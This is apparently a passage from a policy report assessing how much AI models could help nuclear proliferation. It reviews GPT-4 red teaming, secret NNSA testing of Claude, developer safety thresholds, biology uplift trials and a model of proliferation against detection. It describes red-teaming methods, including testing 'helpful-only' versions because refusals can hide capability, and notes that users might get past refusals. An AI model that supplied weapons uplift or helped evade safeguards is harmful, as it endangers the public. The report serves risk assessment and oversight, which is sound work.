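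The method also failed often. Models did poorly on slightly more complicated rules and when the training data mixed two rules without labelling them. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question. When the researchers put up to 200 of the distance statements directly into the prompt, instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous in this way, because real documents are messier and the necessary inferences much harder. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and today's models are far more capable than either, so the conclusion is much less reassuring now.

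For AI developers, the experiment means that deleting every document that states a sensitive fact from the training data may not keep a model from learning it, because the model could infer the fact from what is left. To rule that out, developers would also have to delete the indirect evidence, which in the nuclear field could include ordinary reactor physics and chemistry that students and engineers have good reason to ask about. The deleted documents might also still be online, where a model with web search could read them and reason about them step by step.

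Deleting information could still make the task considerably harder. Identifying the hidden cities took thousands of clues that all pointed to the same answer. Nobody outside the weapons laboratories can say whether the open literature contains that many clues to any particular design secret.

### Diagnosing failures, and the dispute over tacit knowledge

A builder whose equipment fails could describe the problem to a model and upload photographs, video or machine logs. Stewart expected in 2024 that models would soon be able to diagnose faults from images, and they now routinely work with images. This help replaces an experienced colleague who has seen the fault before. If an adviser had suggested contamination on the first day, Iran's engineers would have saved most of the time they lost before they thought of wearing gloves.

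The adviser can only work with what the user reports, however. A user who does not realise that gloves matter will not mention that nobody is wearing them. Weapons laboratories also do not publish their repair logs, so a model would often have to rely on analogies with civilian machines.

Allison and Herzog think that models could do much more than this. In their worst case, AI systems rival an entire weapon design team within a few years, mainly by compressing tacit knowledge. They argue that this could happen without anyone intending it. Companies train general-purpose models on all of science and engineering because customers want broad ability, and the models also gain skills that a weapon builder could use. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the article offers a mathematical model of the race between proliferation and detection, and no experiment in which an AI system taught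 a person a practical skill.

Montgomery holds that tacit knowledge cannot be explained and has to be learned through practice. His three examples are programming a computer, riding a bicycle and designing nuclear weapons. Programming has turned out to be a poor example, because language models learned it from written code and from feedback on whether their programs ran, and they now write working software for people who cannot program. Riding a bicycle still takes physical practice. Weapon design lies between the two. Part of it is judgement about calculations, which resembles programming, and part is a sense of how real materials behaved in tests whose results are secret.

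Bajema and Zarka similarly accept that AI can record experts' insights and suggest how to fix a problem, but not that it can supply dexterity or the ability to improvise when a delicate job goes wrong. They add that working with AI may itself require new practical skills. AI could do more of the hands-on work if it came to control robots capable of it, but the builder would then need the robots too.

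Allison and Herzog are probably right about knowledge that experts could have written down but never did, and Montgomery is probably right about the machinist's touch. They would still disagree about how much of a weapons programme depends on each kind of knowledge.

### Writing and running simulations

Stewart thought help with computer code was one of the most likely ways a language model could assist a weapon builder. Engineers already simulate reactors and missile flight with specialist programs, some of them free to download, but these take time to learn. A model can write the code, fix it when it crashes and explain the output, doing much of a computing specialist's work. Stewart expected models at first to make existing software easier to use, and perhaps later to replace some of it.

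He also considered future models that could design parts and send the designs to a manufacturing service. In 2024 he found that models could not produce functional engineering designs, but he was judging early systems, so his finding is weak evidence about current ones. A manufacturer would still have to accept the order and have the right material, and the customer would have to check that the part was good enough.

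Data is the harder limit on simulation. Bajema and Zarka stress that predictive AI systems need large amounts of relevant, reliable data, which in weapons work is usually scarce, classified or out of reach. A state with an arsenal has this data. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 thought AI could automate parts of nuclear weapons research that have accumulated a lot of data, such as simulations of explosions and studies of how warheads age.

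A newcomer has no archive of test results, and even the American designers, who had one, did not expect their predictions to be exact. A newcomer's program may give a very precise answer, but without test results the newcomer can't tell whether it is off by 2 percent or by half. For a crude first weapon, simple and cautious calculations may be enough, as they apparently were for the Nth Country team. In that case, AI saves effort on work the newcomer could already have done without it.

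### Results that nobody has published

If a model could only repeat its training data, secrecy would protect unpublished information. In 2024, Stewart was unsure whether models could do more. A year later, Allison and Herzog thought this kind of scepticism was weakening, and cited research in which models had produced new proofs and algorithmic shortcuts and proposed chemical reaction mechanisms.

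Even the older models in the hidden-city experiment went slightly beyond their training data, since no document stated that City 50337 was Paris. Secrecy therefore protects a result less if a model can work it out from published facts. How much protection is lost depends partly on whether the model or its user can recognize a correct answer.

A computer can verify a formal proof or test a new algorithm, so a model can make thousands of wrong guesses with little effort and keep the one that works. But someone has to test a proposed chemical reaction in a laboratory.

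Most weapon engineering is more like the chemistry. Bajema and Zarka point out that designs that work in simulation often fail in practice, and that nuclear processes are notoriously sensitive to small errors. Each physical trial takes equipment and time, and some trials use controlled material or produce signals that other governments can detect. A thousand quickly generated guesses are not much help if the builder can test only three.

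Some of the physics can be checked by calculation, and AI's record in mathematics is directly relevant to that work. But three young physicists did that part for a crude fission weapon in the 1960s, without AI. It is harder to say what AI could do for thermonuclear weapons. It is a serious question whether better theory and computing could now replace some of the tests that the same physicists thought necessary, but it mainly concerns states that already have a fission weapon.

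### Planning purchases and concealment

Bajema and Zarka list covert sourcing among the ways AI could help a nuclear programme. A model can compare suppliers, explain trade rules and draft correspondence in any language, work that once took experienced buyers or a middleman like Khan. Montgomery adds that governments could use AI to make fake images and spread false stories to hide a secret programme.

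Planning a purchase is easier than completing it. The buyer still has to place the order, pay for it and get the goods across a border, and suppliers, banks and customs officers can notice at each step. Khan's network was commercially skilled, but British and American intelligence still penetrated it, partly because its customers all needed the same parts. A model may help a buyer write a more believable order, but it cannot reduce the number of unusual items a programme needs. False documents also have to agree with satellite pictures and inspectors' measurements, which the forger does not control.

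### Who gains most

Lone individuals would gain the most in understanding. AI search and tutoring could help a determined amateur learn material that once required a university department. But this knowledge would barely help them build a nuclear weapon, because they would have no fissile material and no realistic way to produce it.

An organised group has more people and money but faces the same obstacle of getting nuclear material. Lackner and Kara think a non-state group could possibly build a crude device from information that is already public, and consider access to material the main bottleneck. If they are right, advice on weapon design adds little, and the most worrying use of AI is combining public records to find a poorly protected site. Tutoring and diagnosis would help a group much more if it already had material, but it would still have to do the work by hand, with little room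 for mistakes and no safe way to practise on the real material.

The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed think states with trained staff stand to gain the most. These states can build AI systems around their own secret data, check the answers and test the promising ones. They may also need help the least, since traditional methods solved many of the problems decades ago. AI specialists and nuclear engineers seldom work in the same teams, and the bureaucracies above them can be slow to change. For an established nuclear power, AI would probably speed up research on weapons the country already knows how to make.

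AI is most likely to change the outcome for a state that has money and a motive but too few experienced engineers. Tutoring could give it more competent staff, and help with diagnosing problems could shorten the delays that wore down earlier programmes. The state would still need enough good engineers to notice when the model was wrong, and leaders willing to listen to them. If Hymans is right about who has sought the bomb since 1970, many such states would be unlikely to have such leaders.

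## What have tests of AI systems shown?

There is little public evidence on how much AI models would help someone build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI published some findings about GPT-4 in 2023. US government specialists have tested Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, but the results are secret. The other useful evidence comes from civil nuclear research, where an American laboratory tested the leading models for a day, and from biology, where developers test much more and publish many of the results.

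### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it asked outside experts to try to misuse the model, which is called red teaming. Some of them examined whether GPT-4 could give people the information they would need for nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, and no less accurate.

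OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough for proliferation, because someone building a weapon would also need controlled materials and laboratory equipment. It thought the main danger was that the model could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. Individuals and groups without scientific training were most likely to benefit. GPT-4 could describe the usual routes to a weapon, comment on a user's plan for acquiring what was needed, and give useful information about equipment and suppliers.

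The model's answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could have set a builder back. Long answers were worse than short ones, especially when the testers asked for instructions with many steps. The model also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity.

The test showed that experts could find some information faster, but not that novices could, because the experts knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer. A novice might have saved the same few hours but accepted a wrong answer. OpenAI also pooled its findings for the four kinds of weapon and did not give the number of questions or an average time saved. Its specific examples concern radiological devices and chemical or biological substances, so quite possibly little of the time saved was on nuclear weapons.

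The best models now handle long technical tasks much better than GPT-4, so GPT-4's vagueness is no longer very reassuring. OpenAI's point about materials and equipment still holds because it does not depend on how good the model is.

### The secret tests of Claude

GPT-4's testers could judge its answers against public knowledge, but only someone who knows real weapon secrets can tell whether a model's answers come close to them. In the United States, many of these people work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, or for the laboratories it oversees.

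Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the testing public that November. The agency had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April and had gone on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in a top secret computing environment. It did not publish its findings, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

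The work continued after the pilot. In 2025 Anthropic announced that NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment and then given the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and Anthropic used it to train a classifier.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it explained its arrangement with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in the model's system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic does not run its own tests for nuclear risks, and it does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests. The agency gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", to protect sensitive information. Anthropic therefore knows much less about Claude's abilities related to nuclear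 weapons than about those related to viruses.

These facts don't show whether the NNSA's testers found anything dangerous. The NNSA helped to build a classifier, but a list of warning signs can describe what a weapon builder would ask even if the model didn't answer well. Anthropic's later release of more capable models doesn't show that the testers found nothing serious either, because a company may release a model with a dangerous ability if it thinks its safeguards are good enough, as Anthropic has done in biology.

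Only the cleared testers and those who read their reports know whether Claude has ever given an answer that would be secret in a government document, whether such answers were right, and whether later models did better than Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic often tests biological knowledge on a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can look like ignorance. It has not said publicly whether the NNSA does the same. If the agency tested only the ordinary version, a reassuring result might reflect Claude's refusals and reveal little about what it could tell someone who got past them.

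### Why nuclear tests are hard to run and publish

A good test of dangerous knowledge needs difficult questions, an answer key and people qualified to mark the answers. For nuclear weapons, the questions, the key and the markers' expertise may all be classified. Even a list of questions without answers could show an outsider which problems weapon designers consider important. The marks are also sensitive, because if the NNSA told a company which of a model's answers had alarmed its staff, the company would learn which answers were right. The committee that supervised the Nth Country Experiment communicated only in writing for the same reason.

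Biologists have more freedom than nuclear scientists to test AI systems openly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a test of practical virology with questions about images, and several developers use it. Expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on average. Anthropic reported about 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave 58 percent for Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test. A multiple-choice score is a poor measure of danger, but outsiders can at least follow the trend and debate what it means.

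Biology also has harmless substitutes for dangerous work, since researchers can ask novices to do ordinary laboratory tasks that use some of the same techniques. Nuclear weapon work has fewer substitutes. A test could cover reactor physics or general engineering, but there is no safe way to simulate working with plutonium in a classroom, and the people who could judge how closely a substitute resembled the real task would often need permission to share that judgment.

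Publication can also do harm by drawing attention to a promising idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* develops common tests and safety measures. It releases material only after expert review, because publications on the subject may create "information and attention hazards".

These are good reasons to keep the questions, answers and detailed scores secret, but weaker reasons to publish nothing at all. The NNSA could probably reveal whether its testers judged a model more useful than a search engine without teaching anybody how to build a weapon. The government did something similar when it let audiences at the Nth Country briefings repeat two facts outside the room, which revealed a lot about the danger and very little about the design. A verdict on an AI model could be a little more sensitive, since potential users would learn which model to choose, but the government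 could limit that problem by reporting on a group of models without naming the best.

### Where nuclear risk ranks in developers' safety policies

Several AI developers publish frameworks that define dangerous levels of ability and the protections a model needs once it reaches them. Nuclear weapons generally get less attention in these frameworks than biological weapons do.

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet a Californian law, that covers radiological, nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats and sets tiers of capability for assessing models. But its more detailed thresholds for weapons cover only chemistry and biology. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It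 reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold and judged that it had not reached the higher one.

Nuclear risk has also become less visible in the company's publications. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a heading that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contents list of the September 2026 card has headings for chemical and biological risks but not for nuclear ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the extra safeguards on the generally available model as covering cybersecurity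 and biology. None of this shows that the NNSA has stopped testing Claude or that Anthropic has switched off its nuclear classifier. Earlier system cards did not include the agency's results either.

Some other developers made similar choices in 2025. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked nuclear and radiological risks together with chemical and biological ones. In April 2025, OpenAI continued to track biological and chemical risks but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, which did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. But Google DeepMind kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together in one threshold of its Frontier Safety Framework.

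Anthropic wrote that it relies on the NNSA because nuclear weapons information is particularly sensitive, which makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate by itself. Biology probably comes before nuclear weapons in testing because fissile material is scarce, while the materials for some biological weapons are much easier to get.

The ranking seems right for individuals and small groups but is less convincing for states. A government with money and a motive but few experienced engineers might eventually be able to produce fissile material. Anthropic's higher threshold for biology is whether a model can replace rare experts on a well-funded team, and the same question would be worth asking about such a nuclear programme. The company has a separate threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and mentions weapons development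 as one relevant field. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold, but its reasons concern the model's contribution to AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons research. A model could also help a weak nuclear programme long before it could do the work of a first-rate one.

### Can a model without the secrets fail in an informative way?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal them, and a classifier to guard them is unnecessary. The same argument applies to the tests. A model that never saw the secrets will do badly on questions about them whether the test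 is good or bad, so a poor result would prove little.

Her premise about the data is plausible. Anthropic says it trained its recent models on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Its web crawler does not access password-protected pages. Some sensitive material may have leaked onto the open web, but a company that trains on these sources has presumably not collected a weapons laboratory's archives.

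Anthropic gave its reasons for the testing before Khlaaf made this criticism, so they answer it only partly. It wrote that the physics that powers reactors also applies to weapons, and that as models become more capable, somebody needs to keep monitoring whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. This is a reason to test each new model, but it doesn't explain what a poor result from an old one proved.

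Khlaaf is right that one model's failure to help is weak evidence about other models. A later one might reason better, and a government could train a model on its own secret documents. But if NNSA specialists could not get useful help from Claude 3 Sonnet, a terrorist group with the same model and no better sources probably couldn't either.

A good result would be more revealing, and more worrying because the training data contains no secrets. The model would have had to find the information in the open literature or work it out, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities.

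Her argument also leaves out practical knowledge that was never secret, such as the need for gloves when assembling a centrifuge. A model could learn much of this from civilian engineering. A test limited to secrets would miss this kind of help. It is not public whether the NNSA's testers looked for it.

### A day at Oak Ridge

Civil nuclear research gives some idea of how well models handle the ordinary engineering. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee on 1 May 2025, where 14 teams of the laboratory's researchers tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems of their own. Six teams worked on fusion and eight on fission.

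The models were best at the early stages of research. They summarised literature, found gaps in it, and planned how to link several simulation programs. One team wrote a concept paper for a fusion control system in a few hours, using ChatGPT to divide the work and combine the parts. Another used a model to produce a complete experimental programme for an advanced reactor, including a budget. In a benign case of the compilation problem, a team working on medical isotopes found that the model could correctly piece together from scattered sources what one of Oak Ridge's own reactors can produce.

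The models did much worse on the details. No team ended the day with finished, reliable code. Teams that needed restricted nuclear simulation programs could not get the models to write working input files for those programs, despite many attempts. Some answers contained wrong values for heat transfer or incorrect citations, and others were too general to be useful. A team looking for new fusion materials got a sensible ranking of known materials but no truly new alloy.

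Almeldein and colleagues treat lack of access to data and restricted programs as the most important limitation. This gives Khlaaf's argument some support, because the models were weakest where they had the least public material to learn from. It is also modest evidence that restricting technical software can slow down people who rely on AI. But the teams struggled with ordinary programming as well, so the workshop could not separate the effect of missing data from a general weakness at coding. Models have become much better at coding since then, and they can now spend hours running a program, reading the error messages and trying again. A user who already has a restricted program and its manual would probably get much further today, but someone who has neither would still have to obtain them.

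The workshop was an informal experiment. The teams chose their own problems and judged their own results, and no comparison group worked without AI, so nobody can say how much time the models saved. The participants were professionals, and they attributed their successes to experts' careful prompting and checking, which would be just as important in a weapons programme. The workshop is therefore mainly evidence of what AI could do for a state with trained nuclear staff, and provides little evidence about what it could do for a novice. It also provides no direct evidence about weapons, since all the projects were civil.

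As remedies, Almeldein and colleagues recommend training data specific to nuclear work and secure AI systems that can handle classified information. Both would favour states that already have weapons laboratories.

### What biology tests say about planning and practical work

Biology is the closest field with published tests of how much AI helps people. These tests suggest that AI can greatly improve a written plan but may help a beginner much less with laboratory work.

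In the trial Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level expertise had four days to write the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group could use the model, and a control group had only the internet. Graders scored each plan between 0 and 1 and counted its critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to stop the plan from working. The group with the model averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's score, so the control group must have averaged about 0.34. In earlier trials, the ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

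Plans written with Opus 4.5 still contained an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic notes that even one would probably be enough to ruin the protocol. The typical plan would still not have worked, even though using the model nearly doubled the score, so a figure such as "1.97 times" doesn't measure the change in the chance of success. If building a weapon also requires many steps to all go right, a much better plan may bring its author closer to the goal without making success much more likely.

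Anthropic has since published evidence that AI can make up for missing specialists. In a defensive exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired PhD biologists with experts in using language models, but only two teams included specialists in plant disease. Those two scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. With only five teams, the result is suggestive, but it is relevant to countries that have good general scientists and no weapon designers. It makes Allison and Herzog's expectation that AI could replace scarce experts more plausible for the planning part of the work.

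The same system card shows how much testers can disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the help Mythos 5.1 gave them in planning a catastrophic attack, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. NNSA testers may disagree as widely about Claude, and a single secret verdict would hide their disagreement.

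The specialists also found that the model gave optimistic plans, dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and sometimes presented guesses as figures for yield or dose. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users kept them in their work. Anthropic cautions that the helpful-only version used in these sessions may be worse in this respect than the released model. The finding still supports the warning by Bajema and Zarka that users without expertise struggle to recognise a plausible mistake, and the model tested was far more capable than those available when they wrote.

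*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skill directly, unlike the studies above, in which participants did not have to make anything. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory with or without access to AI models. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of the tasks.

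This is the closest public evidence on whether AI can pass on the tacit knowledge that weapons programmes need, and it supports Montgomery's view that such knowledge has to come from practice. The evidence is limited, though, because the trial concerned biology and used models from the middle of 2025, which the best current ones far surpass. The finding of "no significant difference" is also compatible with a real but moderate benefit that the trial was too small to detect. And the participants were novices, whereas a state would assign the work to trained technicians, who could describe a fault more accurately and make better use of the answer.

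Some differences between the fields would make AI less useful in nuclear work than in biology. A biology student can repeat a failed experiment with cheap supplies, while a technician shaping a scarce and dangerous metal has few chances to practise. Models are also trained on thousands of published biology protocols and discussions of what goes wrong with them, but most of the people who know the common mistakes in shaping the metal have never been free to publish them. It would be surprising if a model that made no clear difference to lab work in biology made a large difference to this kind of work. The advantage Anthropic measured for people with PhDs writing plans is more likely to carry over, because much of the early work in a nuclear programme is also reading, calculating and planning.

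## How much could AI raise the chance of an undetected weapons programme?

A secret weapons programme is most vulnerable before it has a bomb, while other governments can still stop it with sanctions, sabotage or force. AI could help the programme get through that period unnoticed, or help inspectors find it sooner. The only formal model of these competing effects seems to be the one Allison and Herzog published in Risk Analysis in September 2025. In their model, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years ranges from almost zero to 1.44, depending on the assumptions. Most of those assumptions are educated guesses, so the model cannot give the probability of a hidden programme, but it can help show what that probability depends on.

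### The contest in equations

Allison and Herzog score the ability of proliferators, the states seeking a weapon, to evade detection and the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect them. P(t) is the proliferators' score t years after 2025, and it rises as AI, 3D printing and other technologies improve. D(t) is the detectors' score. The scores have no units, and only the difference between them, P(t) − D(t), matters. This is the proliferators' advantage. P starts at 20 and D at 50, because most specialists think detectors are well ahead today.

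P follows a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate, and a higher g means faster technical progress. P cannot exceed 120, because even perfect design advice does not supply material or industrial capacity. D rises in steps, from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose steps because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

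The gap between the scores determines the chance that detectors notice a programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The 0.1 is a minimum, since any secret programme can be exposed by a defector or a mistake. When the two sides are level, the chance of detection is 55 percent. It is 98 percent when detectors are 10 points ahead and 12 percent when they are 10 points behind, so the formula works almost like a switch. (A simpler formula earlier in the article has the sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as the proliferators pull ahead. The version above fits both the argument and the main results.)

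Allison and Herzog set the rate of secret attempts at 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. They multiply this rate by the chance of evading detection at each moment and add up the results over ten years to get R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts. If attempts are independent, an R(10) of 0.40 means a 33 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

### What drives the results

The model has three speeds of AI progress. In the slow case, AI levels off at about the ability of a good graduate student, and g is set so that P would double every three years without that ceiling. The medium case uses a doubling time of 25 months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its o3 model. The fast case uses seven months, which is how long some AI abilities were taking to double in 2025. Allison and Herzog ran each case with the ordinary detection upgrades and again with a large early investment,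 which raises D to 62 in year 1, 72 in year 3 and 82 in year 6. The overtaking dates in the table follow from their equations.

| AI progress | P overtakes D | R(10) | P overtakes D, with early investment | R(10), with early investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | year 6.27 | 0.17 | year 10.3 | 0.00 |
| Medium | year 4.4 | 0.26 | year 7.2 | 0.13 |
| Fast | year 1.07 | 0.40 | year 1.4 | 0.39 |

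These results are easy to reproduce by hand. Before P overtakes D, detectors catch nearly every attempt. Afterwards they catch little more than the minimum 10 percent, so almost 90 percent of attempts escape. With 0.05 attempts a year, about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 go undetected each year, and R(10) is roughly 0.045 times the number of years left in the decade after P overtakes D. That gives 0.17 in the slow case, with 3.73 years left, and 0.40 in the fast case, with 8.93 years left. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D, which is determined by the assumed starting scores, growth rates and upgrades.

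The same arithmetic explains why early investment achieves so little against fast AI progress. It delays P overtaking D by only about four months, and by year 3 P has passed 100, far above anything the detectors reach. In the slow case, Allison and Herzog report that the investment cuts the expected number by 98 percent, but the reduction is that large only because they stop counting after ten years, a few months before P overtakes D. Over 15 years, with no further upgrades, the expected number would be about 0.21 with the investment and 0.39 without it, which is a much smaller reduction but still worthwhile.

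The highest figure comes from adding the assumption that easier concealment tempts more states to try. The rate of attempts then rises from 0.05 a year towards 0.20 as the proliferators' advantage grows. This barely changes the slow case but raises R(10) in the fast case from 0.40 to 1.44, a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt. Eight years at the full rate would give 1.44, but the printed formula raises the rate more gradually and gives about 1.3. The difference is too small to affect the argument. Early investment lowers R(10) to 0.90, mainly because a smaller advantage tempts fewer states.

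Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection could contain the risk from moderate AI progress, but that fast progress would also require controls on the technology, such as limits on model weights, or efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. Herzog has since put more emphasis on AI companies. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction.

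The temptation effect is the hardest part of the model to defend with evidence. Bajema and Zarka warn against confusing a state's capabilities with its intentions, which they think depend heavily on political will, strategy and tolerance for risk. A government may ignore an easier path to the bomb if it feels safe, or try to build one despite likely discovery if it fears invasion. Allison and Herzog accept that they have simplified the politics. They also found that the size of the temptation effect influences their results more than almost anything else they varied.

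### How much rests on the assumptions

Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic, not a predictive tool, and they published an interactive version so that readers can change the numbers. They chose the steepness of the detection formula to match an IAEA standard, a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. But the model starts with detectors 30 points ahead, and with that lead the formula gives a chance of more than 99.99 percent. It gives 90 percent only when the lead is about 5 points.

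If P starts at 45 instead of 20, so that the model matches the 90 percent standard today, proliferators take the lead in less than a year even with slow AI progress. R(10) is then about 0.41, the same as in the original fast case. Allison and Herzog write that their results are stable if the starting gap changes by up to 20 percent, but raising P enough to cut the gap by 20 percent, from 30 points to 24, increases R(10) in the slow case from 0.17 to about 0.23.

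The 90 percent standard may also be the wrong benchmark, since it is a target for detecting the diversion of material that inspectors already keep accounts of. A secret plant is a different problem, because inspectors first have to discover that it exists. Nobody knows how often they succeed, because undiscovered plants can't be counted.

The estimated rate of attempts has a similar weakness. Allison and Herzog get 0.05 a year by assuming that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme. As a check, they count four programmes uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, then drop Iraq and North Korea because those began earlier. That leaves two in 34 years, or 0.06 a year. They omit Libya, whose secret programme came to light in 2003. Including it would give 0.09. More importantly, they count only programmes that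 were discovered. If others stayed hidden, the real rate was higher, and there is no way to tell from these data how much higher.

The growth rates are harder to justify. The medium and fast cases assume that a state's ability to hide a nuclear programme improves as quickly as computer chips and AI models do. An enrichment plant doesn't become proportionally less visible as models get better at mathematics. AI has advanced quickly since 2025, but that is evidence for a fast-rising P only if the new abilities help with the parts of a programme that give it away.

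Allison and Herzog also overstate the value of raising the minimum chance of detection. They write that an increase from 10 to 15 percent would halve R(10) in the fast cases. Their own formula gives a reduction in risk of only about 6 percent, because the share of attempts that escape detection would fall from 90 to 85 percent. This is consistent with their appendix, which reports that cutting the minimum from 25 to 5 percent raises the risk by about a quarter.

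Another problem is that, in the model, whether an attempt is detected depends only on the balance when it begins. Real programmes take years, so detectors would have many chances to find one, including with equipment acquired after it began. If Hymans is right, many programmes also fail through bad management, so an undetected attempt won't necessarily produce a bomb. Allison and Herzog nevertheless describe R(10) at one point as the number of successful attempts. Detection doesn't guarantee prevention either. The world knew about North Korea's programme long before its first test.

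### Montgomery's case for a small effect

Montgomery's argument bears on both of the model's curves, though he does not discuss the model itself. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to it. In adoption, they put it into regular use. In integration, they change their existing systems to take advantage of it. In stabilization, other states respond and limit the effects. AI has gone through diffusion very quickly. Montgomery expects trouble at the next two stages, because a state needs money, an industrial base and capable organisations to turn a new tool into results. He calls these resources absorption capacity. In the model's terms, AI could improve every seven months while P rises much more slowly.

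His main case, the A.Q. Khan network, also suggests that D responds to P, because the parts its customers shared exposed them. By 2000, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003, they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the BBC China, intercepted. Knowledge of the centrifuges later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. North Korea was better at avoiding detection because it made the parts itself, but only after its orders for metal tubes had given investigators a clue. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not speed it up.

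Montgomery calls the spread of centrifuges a net nonproliferation success. That may be too generous, since the network ran for years and, as he accepts, probably helped North Korea build a larger arsenal. But his account still gives good reason to doubt that D would rise on a fixed schedule while P rose much faster.

Allison and Herzog would answer that governments react too slowly and that AI spreads differently from hardware. The argument about how AI spreads is stronger for AI advice than for nuclear plants.

 

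Agencies could follow the parts that Khan's network shipped, but a conversation with a model running on a government's own computers leaves nothing to intercept. The programme still needs an enrichment plant, though, and Montgomery points out that a building full of centrifuges gives off the same heat however the centrifuges were made. Such heat probably helped analysts find a secret enrichment site in North Korea. AI advice could reduce the number of foreign experts and failed orders that give a programme away, but it has much less effect on the signs of enrichment itself.

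### AI on the inspectors' side

AI can also help detect weapons programmes. Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that language models could advise exporters on which goods need a licence, investigate buyers, and search far more trade records for suspicious patterns than people can read. Models that understand images could help customs officers recognise sensitive equipment. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has used AI for years to monitor foreign nuclear activity, and two American laboratories are developing a model to find signs of diversion in data from reprocessing plants.

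Much of this is a list of possible uses, without estimates of how many hidden programmes they would catch. Pan and Cheng also concede that a cheap open model would be "the perfect assistant" for a terrorist group seeking such weapons. They think companies have too little financial reason to build tools for inspectors, which supports Allison and Herzog's view that the market favours proliferators. They propose taxing AI developers according to the risk their models create and giving them credit for contributing to detection.

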